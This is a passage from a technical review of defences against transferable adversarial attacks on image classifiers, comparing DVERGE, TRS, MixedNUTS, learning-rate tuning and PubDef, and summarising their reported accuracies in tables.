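The objective needs no separate term for unaltered images because x′ⱼ stays close to xₛ. Each member starts as a classifier trained in the standard way. For each batch, the trainer computes the altered images on every member in ten gradient steps, then updates each member once on the images from the others. The trainer picks the layer l at random for each pass through the data.

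DVERGE resembles ensemble adversarial training, which trains one network against attacks from fixed networks, except that all of DVERGE's members keep changing in response to one another. It also differs from ordinary adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacks against itself and has to rely less on non-robust features. A DVERGE member can keep using such features as long as the other members use different ones, and Yang and colleagues attribute DVERGE's higher clean accuracy to this.

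DVERGE takes nearly as long as adversarial training. Training three small ResNets with DVERGE took 10.5 hours on one processor, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for standard training.

In a three-member ensemble, 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one member also fooled another. Larger ensembles limited transfer less reliably. In one five-member ensemble trained with ε = 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth. The main experiments therefore trained ensembles of five and eight with ε = 0.05.

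### Accuracy under transfer attack

Yang and colleagues used a strict test. They made 30 attacked versions of each of 1,000 images, using three standard ensembles as surrogates, several attacks and two loss functions. An image counted as correct only if the target labelled all 30 versions correctly. In a second test, the attacker trained the surrogates with the same method as the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ensembles of eight, with all attacks at 0.03:

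| Training | Clean | Standard surrogates | Surrogates with the same training | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| ADP | 93.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

DVERGE lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises accuracy under transfer attack by 65 points. The attack still makes it misclassify about 29% of the images it otherwise gets right, compared with 6% for the adversarially trained ensemble. Which ensemble is more accurate under attack depends on the perturbation budget. At 0.01, DVERGE is ahead, at 85.2% to 78.2%, because its clean accuracy is higher. The two are almost level at 0.02. At 0.07, DVERGE falls to 11.2%, while the adversarially trained ensemble is at 63.9%.

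One would expect this pattern if DVERGE moves the members' weaknesses apart without removing them, because a larger perturbation can exploit those of several members at once.

Adding members raised DVERGE's accuracy at 0.03 from 51.0% with three members to 55.0% with five and 65.0% with eight, whereas it did not help ensembles with standard training. Raising the training ε had an even larger effect. In a separate comparison of three-member ensembles, raising it from 0.03 to 0.07 increased accuracy under transfer attack from 4.2% to 53.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4%.

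Combining the two kinds of training gave the best accuracy under transfer attack at 0.03. Compared with adversarial training alone, clean accuracy was nearly six points higher and white-box accuracy was eight points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in white-box accuracy to limited capacity, since a network that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

### TRS and the bound on transfer

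GAL makes the members' gradients point in different directions, but that isn't enough to stop transfer, because two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that are close together. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument precise by proving upper and lower bounds on the chance that an attack transfers.

The bounds depend on gradient similarity and smoothness, the two properties that Zhang, Hu and colleagues later measured in mixup and CutMix surrogates. A network is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two images, so a smaller β means a smoother network. For an untargeted attack with an L2 budget of ε, the upper bound, as Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, restate it, is

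P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( L_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

"Transfer" means that both networks F and G label the image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. ξ_F and ξ_G are their average losses on ordinary images, B is the largest size of either gradient, and S is the highest gradient similarity for any image. L_min is the smallest loss that either network has for any wrong label on any image. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

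Suppose, for illustration, that the average losses add up to 0.1, L_min is 3, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.1. With identical gradient directions (S = 1), the bound is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) lower it to 8%. But if the networks are also ten times less smooth, so that βε² is 1, the bound rises to 34%.

Real networks rarely meet the theorem's conditions. If either network confidently gives a wrong label to even one image, L_min is close to zero and the bound no longer applies. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee for any particular ensemble.

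*TRS* also proves a lower bound on how often attacks transfer, in the same form that Zhang, Hu and colleagues later used. The bound is smaller for less smooth networks, but a smaller bound doesn't show that attacks transfer less often.

TRS training penalises both properties. In outline, its loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · (similarity of the members' gradients) + λ₂ · (lack of smoothness)

*TRS* reports that these ensembles were much more robust than ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that both penalties contributed. Much of the evidence came from eight white-box attacks. Smoothness can help a single network against such attacks, so part of the gain may come from more robust members rather than from greater differences between them. PubDef, a later defence, was compared with DVERGE and TRS under 264 transfer attacks.

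### Pairing a robust network with a standard one

An ensemble can also combine different kinds of classifier. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one to regain some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. Neither network needs further training.

MixedNUTS blends the two networks' outputs with a fixed weight α. An attacked standard network is often very confident in its wrong answer, which would skew a plain average, so the method first applies a nonlinear function to the logits. This function changes a network's confidence but hardly affects its accuracy. An algorithm chooses the function's three parameters by grid search.

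As an invented example, suppose the two networks have equal weights and an attack makes the standard network give 0.95 to a wrong label and 0.02 to the right one. The robust network gives 0.10 to the wrong label and 0.60 to the right one. In the plain average, the wrong label wins by 0.525 to 0.31. If the function changes the robust network's confidence to 0.99 for the right label and 0.002 for the wrong one, the right label wins by 0.505 to 0.476. On an ordinary image where the robust network is unsure, the function can leave its confidence low enough that the standard network's output determines the label.

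On ImageNet, the combined model reached 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% under AutoAttack. Its robust component, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, reaches 78.7% and 59.6% on its own. Compared with Swin-L alone, the combination raised clean accuracy by almost three points and lowered robust accuracy by about one, but it needs two large networks with 394 million parameters in total.

This ensemble ranked second among the models that Djilani and colleagues tested but did surprisingly badly against transfer attacks. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks from standard surrogates; BASES also uses queries.

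| Target | Momentum, 4/255 | Resizing and blur, 4/255 | BASES, 4/255 | Momentum, 16/255 | Resizing and blur, 16/255 | BASES, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1.68 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 11.24 | 17.95 | 13.76 |
| Robust Swin-L alone | 0.56 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 3.43 | 6.84 | 4.79 |
| Swin-L with a standard network | 2.03 | 1.76 | 4.77 | 6.23 | 7.52 | 10.12 |

At 4/255, seven of the twelve attacks that use surrogates fooled the ensemble more often than the much older ResNet-50, though never by more than two points. Djilani and colleagues write that the pattern persists at larger budgets, but in their figures for 16/255, all twelve attacks fooled the ensemble less often than ResNet-50. The comparison with Swin-L is more consistent, since adding the standard network made all twelve attacks 1.5 to 4.4 times as successful at 4/255.

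Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard half makes the ensemble vulnerable to these attacks. The surrogates are also standard networks, so a perturbation that fools them will often fool the standard half. The robust half can usually outvote it, but not on images where the robust half has low confidence or was wrong even before the attack. Those include the images on which the ensemble regained its clean accuracy, since only the standard half classified them correctly.

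AutoAttack hardly reveals this weakness. It already lowers Swin-L's accuracy by about 19 points, so a few more errors caused by the standard half barely change the ranking. But a transfer attack from a standard surrogate changes Swin-L's label on only about 1% of images, so a similar number of extra errors can double or quadruple that rate.

Results with an adversarially trained surrogate support this explanation. With that surrogate, the momentum attack fooled the ensemble on 7.59% of images and Swin-L alone on 8.94%.

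The ensemble's poor rank also depends on the metric, since Djilani and colleagues count changed labels rather than measure accuracy. If the momentum attack at 4/255 changes the ensemble's label on 2.03% of images, the ensemble must still be right on at least 79% of images. The robust ResNet-50, with a clean accuracy of 63.9%, can't be right on more than about 66%. The ensemble is therefore much better than the ResNet-50 for a defender who cares about correct labels under attack.

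### Learning rates and separate training data

Zimmer and Karame asked whether a defender can make a network differ from the attacker's surrogates by changing only ordinary training settings. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255, computed on ten standard surrogates of various architectures. The attack searches for perturbations in regions where the surrogates' loss is high and fairly flat. They also ran the query attack Square with 500 queries per image.

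Some of the ensembles trained every member on all the data from different random starting weights. Others gave each member its own separate share. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Target | Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One network | 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| One network | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Seven networks, same data | 0.1 | 96 | 0 | 40 |
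| Seven networks, same data | 0.0001 | 87 | 52 | 28 |
| Three networks, separate data | 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| Three networks, separate data | 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| Seven networks, separate data | 0.1 | 86 | 63 | 41 |

Cutting the learning rate from the default of 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single network's accuracy under transfer attack from 0% to 48% and lowered its clean accuracy by 12 points. At a rate of 0.01, accuracy under attack was still only 1%, and most of the change came at lower rates.

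Seven networks trained on the same data at the default learning rate did no better than one, which agrees with the results for standard ensembles in *DVERGE*. Training the members on separate data greatly improved accuracy under transfer attack, even without a lower learning rate. With seven members, it reached 63%, at a clean accuracy of 86%. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the members being more different from each other and less smooth. Each member also had much less data, which explains the drop in clean accuracy.

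The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where they tested only the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 65 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.002 | 56 | 21 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |

Reducing the value from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transfer attack by ten points but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. Reducing it further to 0.001 lowered all three figures.

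Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10. For this comparison, Zimmer and Karame tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size for each kind of target to find ones with good accuracy under both attacks. The figures for adversarial training below are calculated from the differences they report.

| CIFAR-10 target | Clean | Transfer attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
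| One network, tuned | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven networks, same data, tuned | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five networks, separate data, tuned | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarially trained | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Tuning brought the five-member ensemble within seven points of adversarial training under transfer attack, but it stayed 24 points behind under the Square attack. Its main advantage is that it takes less computation to train. Zimmer and Karame say adversarial training takes up to 40 hours of processor time per model, while their tuned networks needed fewer passes through the data than networks with default settings.

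The attack in these tests was also unusually strong. It made the adversarially trained network lose about a fifth of its correct answers, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network lost only about 1.5% at the same budget under PGD from one standard surrogate.

### If the attacker copies the settings

All ten surrogates used default settings, so the experiments show only how well a tuned target resists an attacker who doesn't tune the surrogates. An attacker who suspects that the target was trained with a low learning rate can train surrogates with one too, but Zimmer and Karame did not test this.

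The results for DVERGE suggest that training surrogates with the target's own method can help an attacker a great deal. When Yang and colleagues did this, DVERGE's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight members and from 51.0% to 23.8% for three. GAL's accuracy also fell sharply. Both methods make an ensemble's members differ from one another, but a second ensemble trained in the same way may divide up the features similarly.

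Copying the target's training doesn't always help an attacker. ADP ensembles were slightly more accurate under attacks from other ADP ensembles than under attacks from standard ensembles. Mixup and CutMix surrogates also did worse than standard surrogates against targets trained with the same augmentation, perhaps because they were less smooth. A low learning rate makes networks less smooth too. Copied settings may therefore give an attacker gradients that are closer to the target's but less reliable across the whole perturbation budget.

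It is unclear which effect would be larger. The 48% for a single network and the 63% for seven networks with separate data are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't adapt. An adaptive attacker could also mix surrogates trained at several learning rates, without knowing the target's settings.

### Why smooth and unsmooth networks can both resist

Zimmer and Karame conclude that transfer attacks are less likely to succeed against less smooth networks. But they are least likely to succeed against adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training usually makes networks smoother.

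The bound from *TRS* doesn't by itself favour rough networks. Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, but a less smooth target has a larger β, which makes the formula's denominator smaller and the bound larger. Their argument works only if gradient similarity also falls enough to outweigh this. In their measurements, the median similarity between a default surrogate and the target did fall, from about 0.25 at high learning rates to close to zero at the lowest.

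The two kinds of target can resist for different reasons. To a first approximation, a transferred perturbation of size ε raises the target's loss by

ε · (size of the target's gradient) · (cosine similarity with the surrogate's gradient)

A low learning rate reduces the last factor, while adversarial training mainly reduces the middle one. Suppose that ε is 1 and that the label changes once the loss has risen by 2. The gradient sizes here are invented, and the similarities only loosely follow the measurements:

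| Target | Gradient size | Similarity | Rise from a transferred step | Rise along its own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Low learning rate | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The transferred step fools only the standard network. A step along the target's own gradient also fools the network with the low learning rate, which is still vulnerable, but in directions other than the surrogate's gradient. Neither step fools the adversarially trained network. The approximation is rough because real losses curve, especially in less smooth networks.

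Square tests this account because it searches for harmful changes on the target itself and needs no surrogate. On CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduced a single network's accuracy under Square from 26% to 13%, while its accuracy under transfer attack rose to 48%. The adversarially trained network was 68% accurate under Square and 69% accurate under transfer attack.

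## Training against attacks from public models

Low learning rates and separate training data make a network differ from an attacker's likely surrogates. A defender can also collect those surrogates, compute attacks on them and train on the results. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that anyone can download. The resulting PubDef networks have close to normal clean accuracy and resist many transfer attacks at small perturbation budgets, but they have no white-box robustness.

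### The attacker PubDef is meant to stop

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker with these powers:

- The attacker can download every public model for the same task and compute gradients on it.
- The attacker can't train or fine-tune a network, either for lack of suitable training data or because the effort would cost more than the attack is worth.
- The attacker can submit one or more altered images to the target, but not the long series that a query-based attack needs.

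On their project page, Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker is weaker than the usual ones. They chose it because such attacks need the fewest resources and because, in their view, no measure outside the model can stop them. Keeping the weights secret prevents white-box attacks, and a service can limit, monitor or disturb queries. The limit on queries best suits tasks like login checks and malware detection, where a single failed attempt can expose the attacker.

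The experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whose training images are public. An attacker could easily train a surrogate on these images, so the results are relevant mainly to classifiers whose training data is private.

### A game with a finite number of attacks

With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker has *s* · *a* options, each pairing one model with one algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy under attack.

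In the simple version, the defender trains a separate network against each pair and picks one of them to label each image. Suppose there are two pairs, and each network is 95% accurate against its own pair and 45% accurate against the other. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker chooses the other pair, and accuracy is 45%. If the defender picks a network at random, accuracy is 70% whichever pair the attacker chooses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the defender and attacker each have an optimal random mix, which linear programming can find. For four public models and the PGD attack, the defender's best mix gave 73.0% accuracy.

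A single network trained against all four sources did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. But the theorem no longer applies when the defender can choose any weights, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the best strategy, so PubDef uses approximations.

### The training loss and its cost

PubDef trains one network on ordinary and attacked images together:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f_θ(xᵢ), y) ]

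Here xᵢ is the image attacked with pair i, and the weights πᵢ add up to 1. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways to set the weights. On CIFAR-10, picking one pair at random for each training step gave 88.6% accuracy under attack, close to the best result of 88.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 58.6% with a random pair, 62.3% with equal weights, and 63.0% with weights proportional to each pair's recent loss.

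The attacked images don't depend on θ, so the trainer can compute them all before training starts. Ensemble adversarial training also used fixed networks, but it mixed in one-step attacks on the network being trained. PubDef takes all its attacks from public models and computes them with PGD.

Let T be the time for one pass through the data with ordinary adversarial training. For N passes, PubDef takes about

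16T + 0.2NT

The first term covers computing four attacked versions of every image for each of four sources, using ten PGD steps. Each training step then uses only the original image and one attacked version, which takes about a fifth as long as a step of adversarial training. Over 50 passes, PubDef takes 26T and adversarial training takes 50T. The attacked images can also be reused in any number of later training runs. Keeping one version per source instead of four would reduce the total to about 14T. This change lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

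The example applies less well to ImageNet. Salman and colleagues trained their robust ResNet-50 with three attack steps, which takes about four gradient computations per image in each pass, or 200 over 50 passes. The PubDef loss that reached 63.0% uses attacks from all three ImageNet sources at every training step. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 120 gradient computations per image before training and 200 during it. PubDef would then save time only if the defender reused the attacked images to train other networks.

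### Choosing the public models

Training on every public model would take a lot of compute, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small but varied set. They found that a source model's training procedure mattered more than its architecture. They sorted the public models into four groups: standard, L∞ adversarially trained, L2 adversarially trained, and corruption-robust. For ImageNet, the corruption-robust group includes SIN-IN and an AugMix network.

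The selection started with the most robust model from each of the three robust groups and an arbitrary model from the standard group. After training, the new network was tested against attacks generated on all the public models. If attacks from another model in a group did much more damage than those from the chosen one, that model replaced it. CIFAR-10 needed no replacements, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each.

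Leaving out one source at a time on CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Sources used in training | Clean | Worst attack | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 96.1 | 88.6 | – |
| No standard source | 95.4 | 83.4 | −5.2 |
| No L∞ source | 95.3 | 80.6 | −8.0 |
| No L2 source | 95.0 | 60.1 | −28.5 |
| No corruption-robust source | 94.9 | 56.9 | −31.7 |

The most damaging attack always came from the group left out of training. When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the missing source with a second source from another group, the groups kept the same order of importance, but the loss from leaving out the corruption-robust group shrank notably. Some of the 31.7-point loss therefore came from having one fewer source.

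Robustness transferred between groups mostly in one direction. A network trained only on attacks from an L2 source was over 80% accurate against attacks from the L∞ group, and training on a corruption-robust source gave similar protection against attacks from the standard group. Training on an L∞ source gave little robustness to attacks from the L2 group.

Using 8, 12 or 24 source models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about a point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. The choice of models mattered more. With a random model from each group, accuracy under attack averaged 77.3%, 11 points lower than with the default models. When the groups were random too, it averaged 62.9%, which is worse than adversarial training.

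For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues left out the group of L2-trained models because such models were hard to find and RobustBench had none. But Salman and colleagues had released many L2-trained ImageNet networks in 2020. An attacker could download one of these, and the ImageNet results don't include any attacks from this group. On CIFAR-10, leaving the group out of training greatly reduced robustness.

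### Results under 264 attacks

The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks. For each defence, Sitawarin and colleagues report accuracy under the most damaging attack. The table gives clean accuracy followed by this figure, both in per cent. DVERGE and TRS are the ensembles whose members are trained to have different weaknesses.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
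|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| DVERGE | 88.6 / 33.4 | – | – |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 / 59.6 | 6.3 / 2.1 | – |
| TRS | 90.7 / 30.1 | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 / 66.7 | 63.9 / 39.1 | – |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy is about 20 points higher than an adversarially trained network's under attack and 11 points higher on clean images. The worst attack causes PubDef to misclassify about 8% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, compared with 19% for the adversarially trained network.

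DVERGE does far worse here than in its own paper, where an ensemble of eight networks was 65.0% accurate under attack. That test used only standard surrogates, whereas half of the 24 models here are robust. Sitawarin and colleagues also applied TRS's penalties between one new network and a set of fixed public models, and the new network was 49.9% accurate under attack. Making a network's gradients differ from those of the public models was much less effective than training on the attacks.

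The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained baseline is a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, and so is one of the 24 attack sources. If these are the same network, some of the "transfer" attacks on the baseline were white-box attacks. The baseline's accuracy under the transfer attacks is 36.2%, very close to its 35.0% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 baseline also seems to be among the sources, and its accuracy under attack is similarly low. The CIFAR-10 baseline isn't among the sources, so that comparison is more trustworthy.

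The 0.0% for the undefended ImageNet network is suspicious for the same reason. In *RobustBlack*, the best attack on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded about 90% of the time at 4/255, the budget used here.

Scoring by the worst of 264 attacks is demanding, but less strict than the DVERGE test, which required each image to survive every attack. The threat model lets an attacker submit more than one image, so they could try several attacks on the same picture.

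### Attacks not used in training

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, all of them PGD. The breakdown for ImageNet, which is easiest to read in the first version of the paper, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), shows where accuracy fell:

| Source model | Attack algorithm | Worst accuracy on ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | PGD | 70.6 |
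| New | PGD | 68.6 |
| Used in training | New | 63.0 |
| New | New | 63.0 |

New attack algorithms lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, while new source models lowered it by only 2.0. The strongest attack combined momentum, image mixing, blur and random resizing on a standard ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.6%, and on CIFAR-100 from 52.6% to 50.8%.

Part of any such drop is inevitable, because the strongest of many attacks will usually be stronger than the strongest of three. The defender had also used attacks from the new sources to decide which models to swap in, so those sources weren't completely new.

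Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average cosine similarity between perturbations was 0.23 within the L∞ group and 0.24 within the L2 group. For three random images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within each of these groups. However, each group has only 44 perturbations per image, from four models and 11 algorithms, so 15 is less striking than it would be for a large sample. Within the standard group, the average similarity was 0.04, so similarity does not explain the good generalisation among standard sources.

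Attacks computed on several public models at once did not break PubDef either. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles with one model from each group and ran all 11 algorithms on them. The strongest of these ensemble attacks left the CIFAR-10 network with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the best attack from a single model. The researchers left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

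### White-box attacks, queries and private surrogates

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues accept this and recommend the method only where the weights can stay secret. They warn that an attacker can extract the weights from software installed on users' devices.

PubDef is also weak against queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks with Square, then added a defence that puts random noise on each submitted image. These are accuracies in per cent, with a noise standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1:

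| Network | Clean | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Undefended, with noise | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

With noise, PubDef is slightly more accurate than the adversarially trained network under both attacks, but its lead in clean accuracy shrinks from almost 11 points to four. A defender who needs protection from both query and transfer attacks therefore can't expect the 96.1% clean accuracy in the main results.

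An attacker who knows about the noise might also repeat each query and average the answers. Sitawarin and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that existing query defences might fail against a knowledgeable attacker. They dropped the warning from the later version, but their conference slides still list better defences against sophisticated query attacks as future work.

The threat model also excludes an attacker who trains a private surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined, well-funded attacker could do this by collecting images and paying people to label them, or by using the target model's outputs as labels. They reply that PubDef is meant to stop the easiest attacks with little loss of clean accuracy.

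The PubDef experiments did not include the most obvious private surrogate, a second PubDef network trained on the same public sources. Using a surrogate trained the same way as DVERGE roughly halved DVERGE's accuracy under attack. PubDef may fare better or worse, but an attacker could copy its training with little guesswork because the method and the sources are public. If someone published the weights of a PubDef network, attackers could use it as a public model without training anything.

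All the attacks in the transfer test also had L∞ budgets, so the results don't show how PubDef would handle attacks with L2 budgets, visible patches or changes of colour.

### A later test at a larger budget

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, included the ImageNet PubDef network in a comparison of 24 attacks, using a standard ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. Their budget was 16/255, four times that of the original test. They used 5,000 images that four standard convolutional networks labelled correctly. The table shows the share of wrong labels, in per cent, without an attack and under five of the attacks:

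| Attack | Standard DenseNet-121 | Standard Inception v3 | Standard ViT | PubDef | L∞ adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 48.7 | 22.1 |
| Random resizing | 99.0 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 85.5 | 22.9 |
| PGD on a lightly L2-trained surrogate | 99.1 | 89.2 | 63.1 | 93.9 | 24.8 |
| PGD on an L∞-trained surrogate | 77.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
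| Generator (GAPF) | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 23.4 |

PubDef offers little protection at this budget. It mislabels 85.5% of the images when attacked with random resizing on a public ResNet-50, an attack well within the original threat model. The undefended Inception v3 and ViT both do better against this attack, though PubDef is at a disadvantage because it shares the surrogate's ResNet-50 architecture.

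Attacks from standard surrogates barely raise the adversarially trained network's error rate. It is 22% to 23% under these attacks, and nearly all of those errors were present without them. Zhao and colleagues caution that their PubDef figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because they tested with a larger budget. The adversarially trained network was also trained at 8/255, half the test budget, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *S4ST*, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at only 1/255 lost 31% of its correct answers to a strong attack at 16/255.

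A likely reason is that PubDef learns to handle particular perturbations and is not trained against others nearby. A larger budget lets the attacker use patterns that differ more from those in the training set. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that defences that clean the image first worked well only against perturbations like those they were built to remove.

The L2-trained surrogate is relevant to the group missing from PubDef's ImageNet sources. PGD on this surrogate caused nearly twice the error rate of PGD on the standard surrogate. It also raised error rates on the standard networks, so the missing group may not be the main cause of the increase. Testing the same surrogate at 4/255 would show more clearly how much the omission matters.

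### Other ways to avoid the cost of adversarial training

Later defences also try to resist transfer without the usual loss of clean accuracy, but take different routes. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, train a network to guess at random on ordinary images and to give the right label once a fixed pattern τ is added. The deployed classifier adds the pattern itself, so users see

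f_target(x) = f(x + τ)

Removing the pattern τ raises the loss quickly on every image, which gives the network a known direction of weakness. There is no particular reason for a perturbation computed on an ordinary surrogate to point in that direction. Yu and colleagues found that a larger pattern increased resistance to transfer but slightly lowered clean accuracy, and that learning the pattern along with the weights improved this trade-off. Their analysis assumes that the loss is close to linear between x and x + τ, which becomes less likely as the pattern grows.

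*MAPE* (2026) uses attacks from several sources to train a separate network that removes perturbations. One such network can protect different classifiers without retraining them, whereas PubDef must train each one. However, the network adds a step every time a classifier labels an image. At 8/255, it outperformed two other cleaning methods, including the HGD denoiser, when protecting a VGG-19 and a small vision transformer not used in its training.

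In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the game between attacker and defender rather than the training method. The attacker chooses a standard or defended surrogate, and the defender chooses a standard or defended target. They calculated the payoffs from measurements of nine attacks and 181 models, then compared a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker already knows the defender's choice.

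For a fixed attack, this knowledge lowered the defender's accuracy by an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the difference was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues recommend that defenders conceal whether a model is defended, although the benefit is tiny by these figures. PubDef's reported scores don't depend on this secrecy, because Sitawarin and colleagues let the attacker use whichever source and algorithm lowered accuracy the most.

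## Attacks launched from robust models, and the effect of test conditions

Most of the low success rates reported so far for adversarially trained targets come from attacks computed on standard networks. An attacker who suspects the target is robust can instead download a robust network to use as the surrogate. This raises success rates against robust targets several times over, though they stay well below white-box rates at small perturbation budgets. Published results conflict on whether a robust surrogate helps or hurts against standard targets, and perturbation size seems to explain much of the disagreement.

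### Robust surrogates against robust targets

Djilani and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate in the third experiment of *RobustBlack*. For most attacks they used a standard and an adversarially trained version of WideResNet-101-2, a deeper and wider relative of ResNet-50. BASES and TREMBA also drew on Liu and colleagues' robust Swin-B. The budget was 4/255, and any change of label counted as a success. Each cell gives the success rate from standard surrogates and then from robust ones, in per cent:

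| Attack | Robust Swin-L | Robust ResNet-18 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.51 / 8.94 | 0.98 / 12.44 | 51.62 / 15.96 |
| Random resizing | 0.88 / 8.72 | 1.51 / 13.83 | 65.95 / 15.28 |
| Image mixing (Admix) | 0.93 / 8.21 | 1.88 / 14.40 | 64.75 / 15.22 |
| Random changes inside the surrogate (Ghost) | 0.53 / 8.16 | 1.13 / 14.15 | 49.36 / 17.95 |
| Many versions of the surrogate (LGV) | 1.10 / 1.57 | 2.17 / 2.78 | 87.39 / 81.34 |
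| BASES, with queries | 1.26 / 12.55 | 2.36 / 11.95 | 81.08 / 17.94 |
| TREMBA, with queries | 1.25 / 4.40 | 4.06 / 10.58 | 89.56 / 67.54 |

Robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 points on average across 11 attacks and four robust targets, but lowered it by 35 points on the standard ResNet-50. An attacker who guesses wrongly whether the target was robustly trained therefore loses most of the attack's strength in either case.

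BASES achieved the highest success rate on Swin-L, 12.55%, which is about half the share of correct answers that AutoAttack turns into errors with full access to the network's weights. This isn't a pure transfer result, because BASES queries the target. The rate is also partly due to similarity between the models, since one of the surrogates was a Swin-B trained by the same team with the same recipe. On the robust ResNet-18, which comes from a different team, BASES did slightly worse than the plain momentum attack. The momentum attack is the cleaner test of transfer because it used one unrelated surrogate and no queries, and its success rate on Swin-L still rose from 0.51% to 8.94%.

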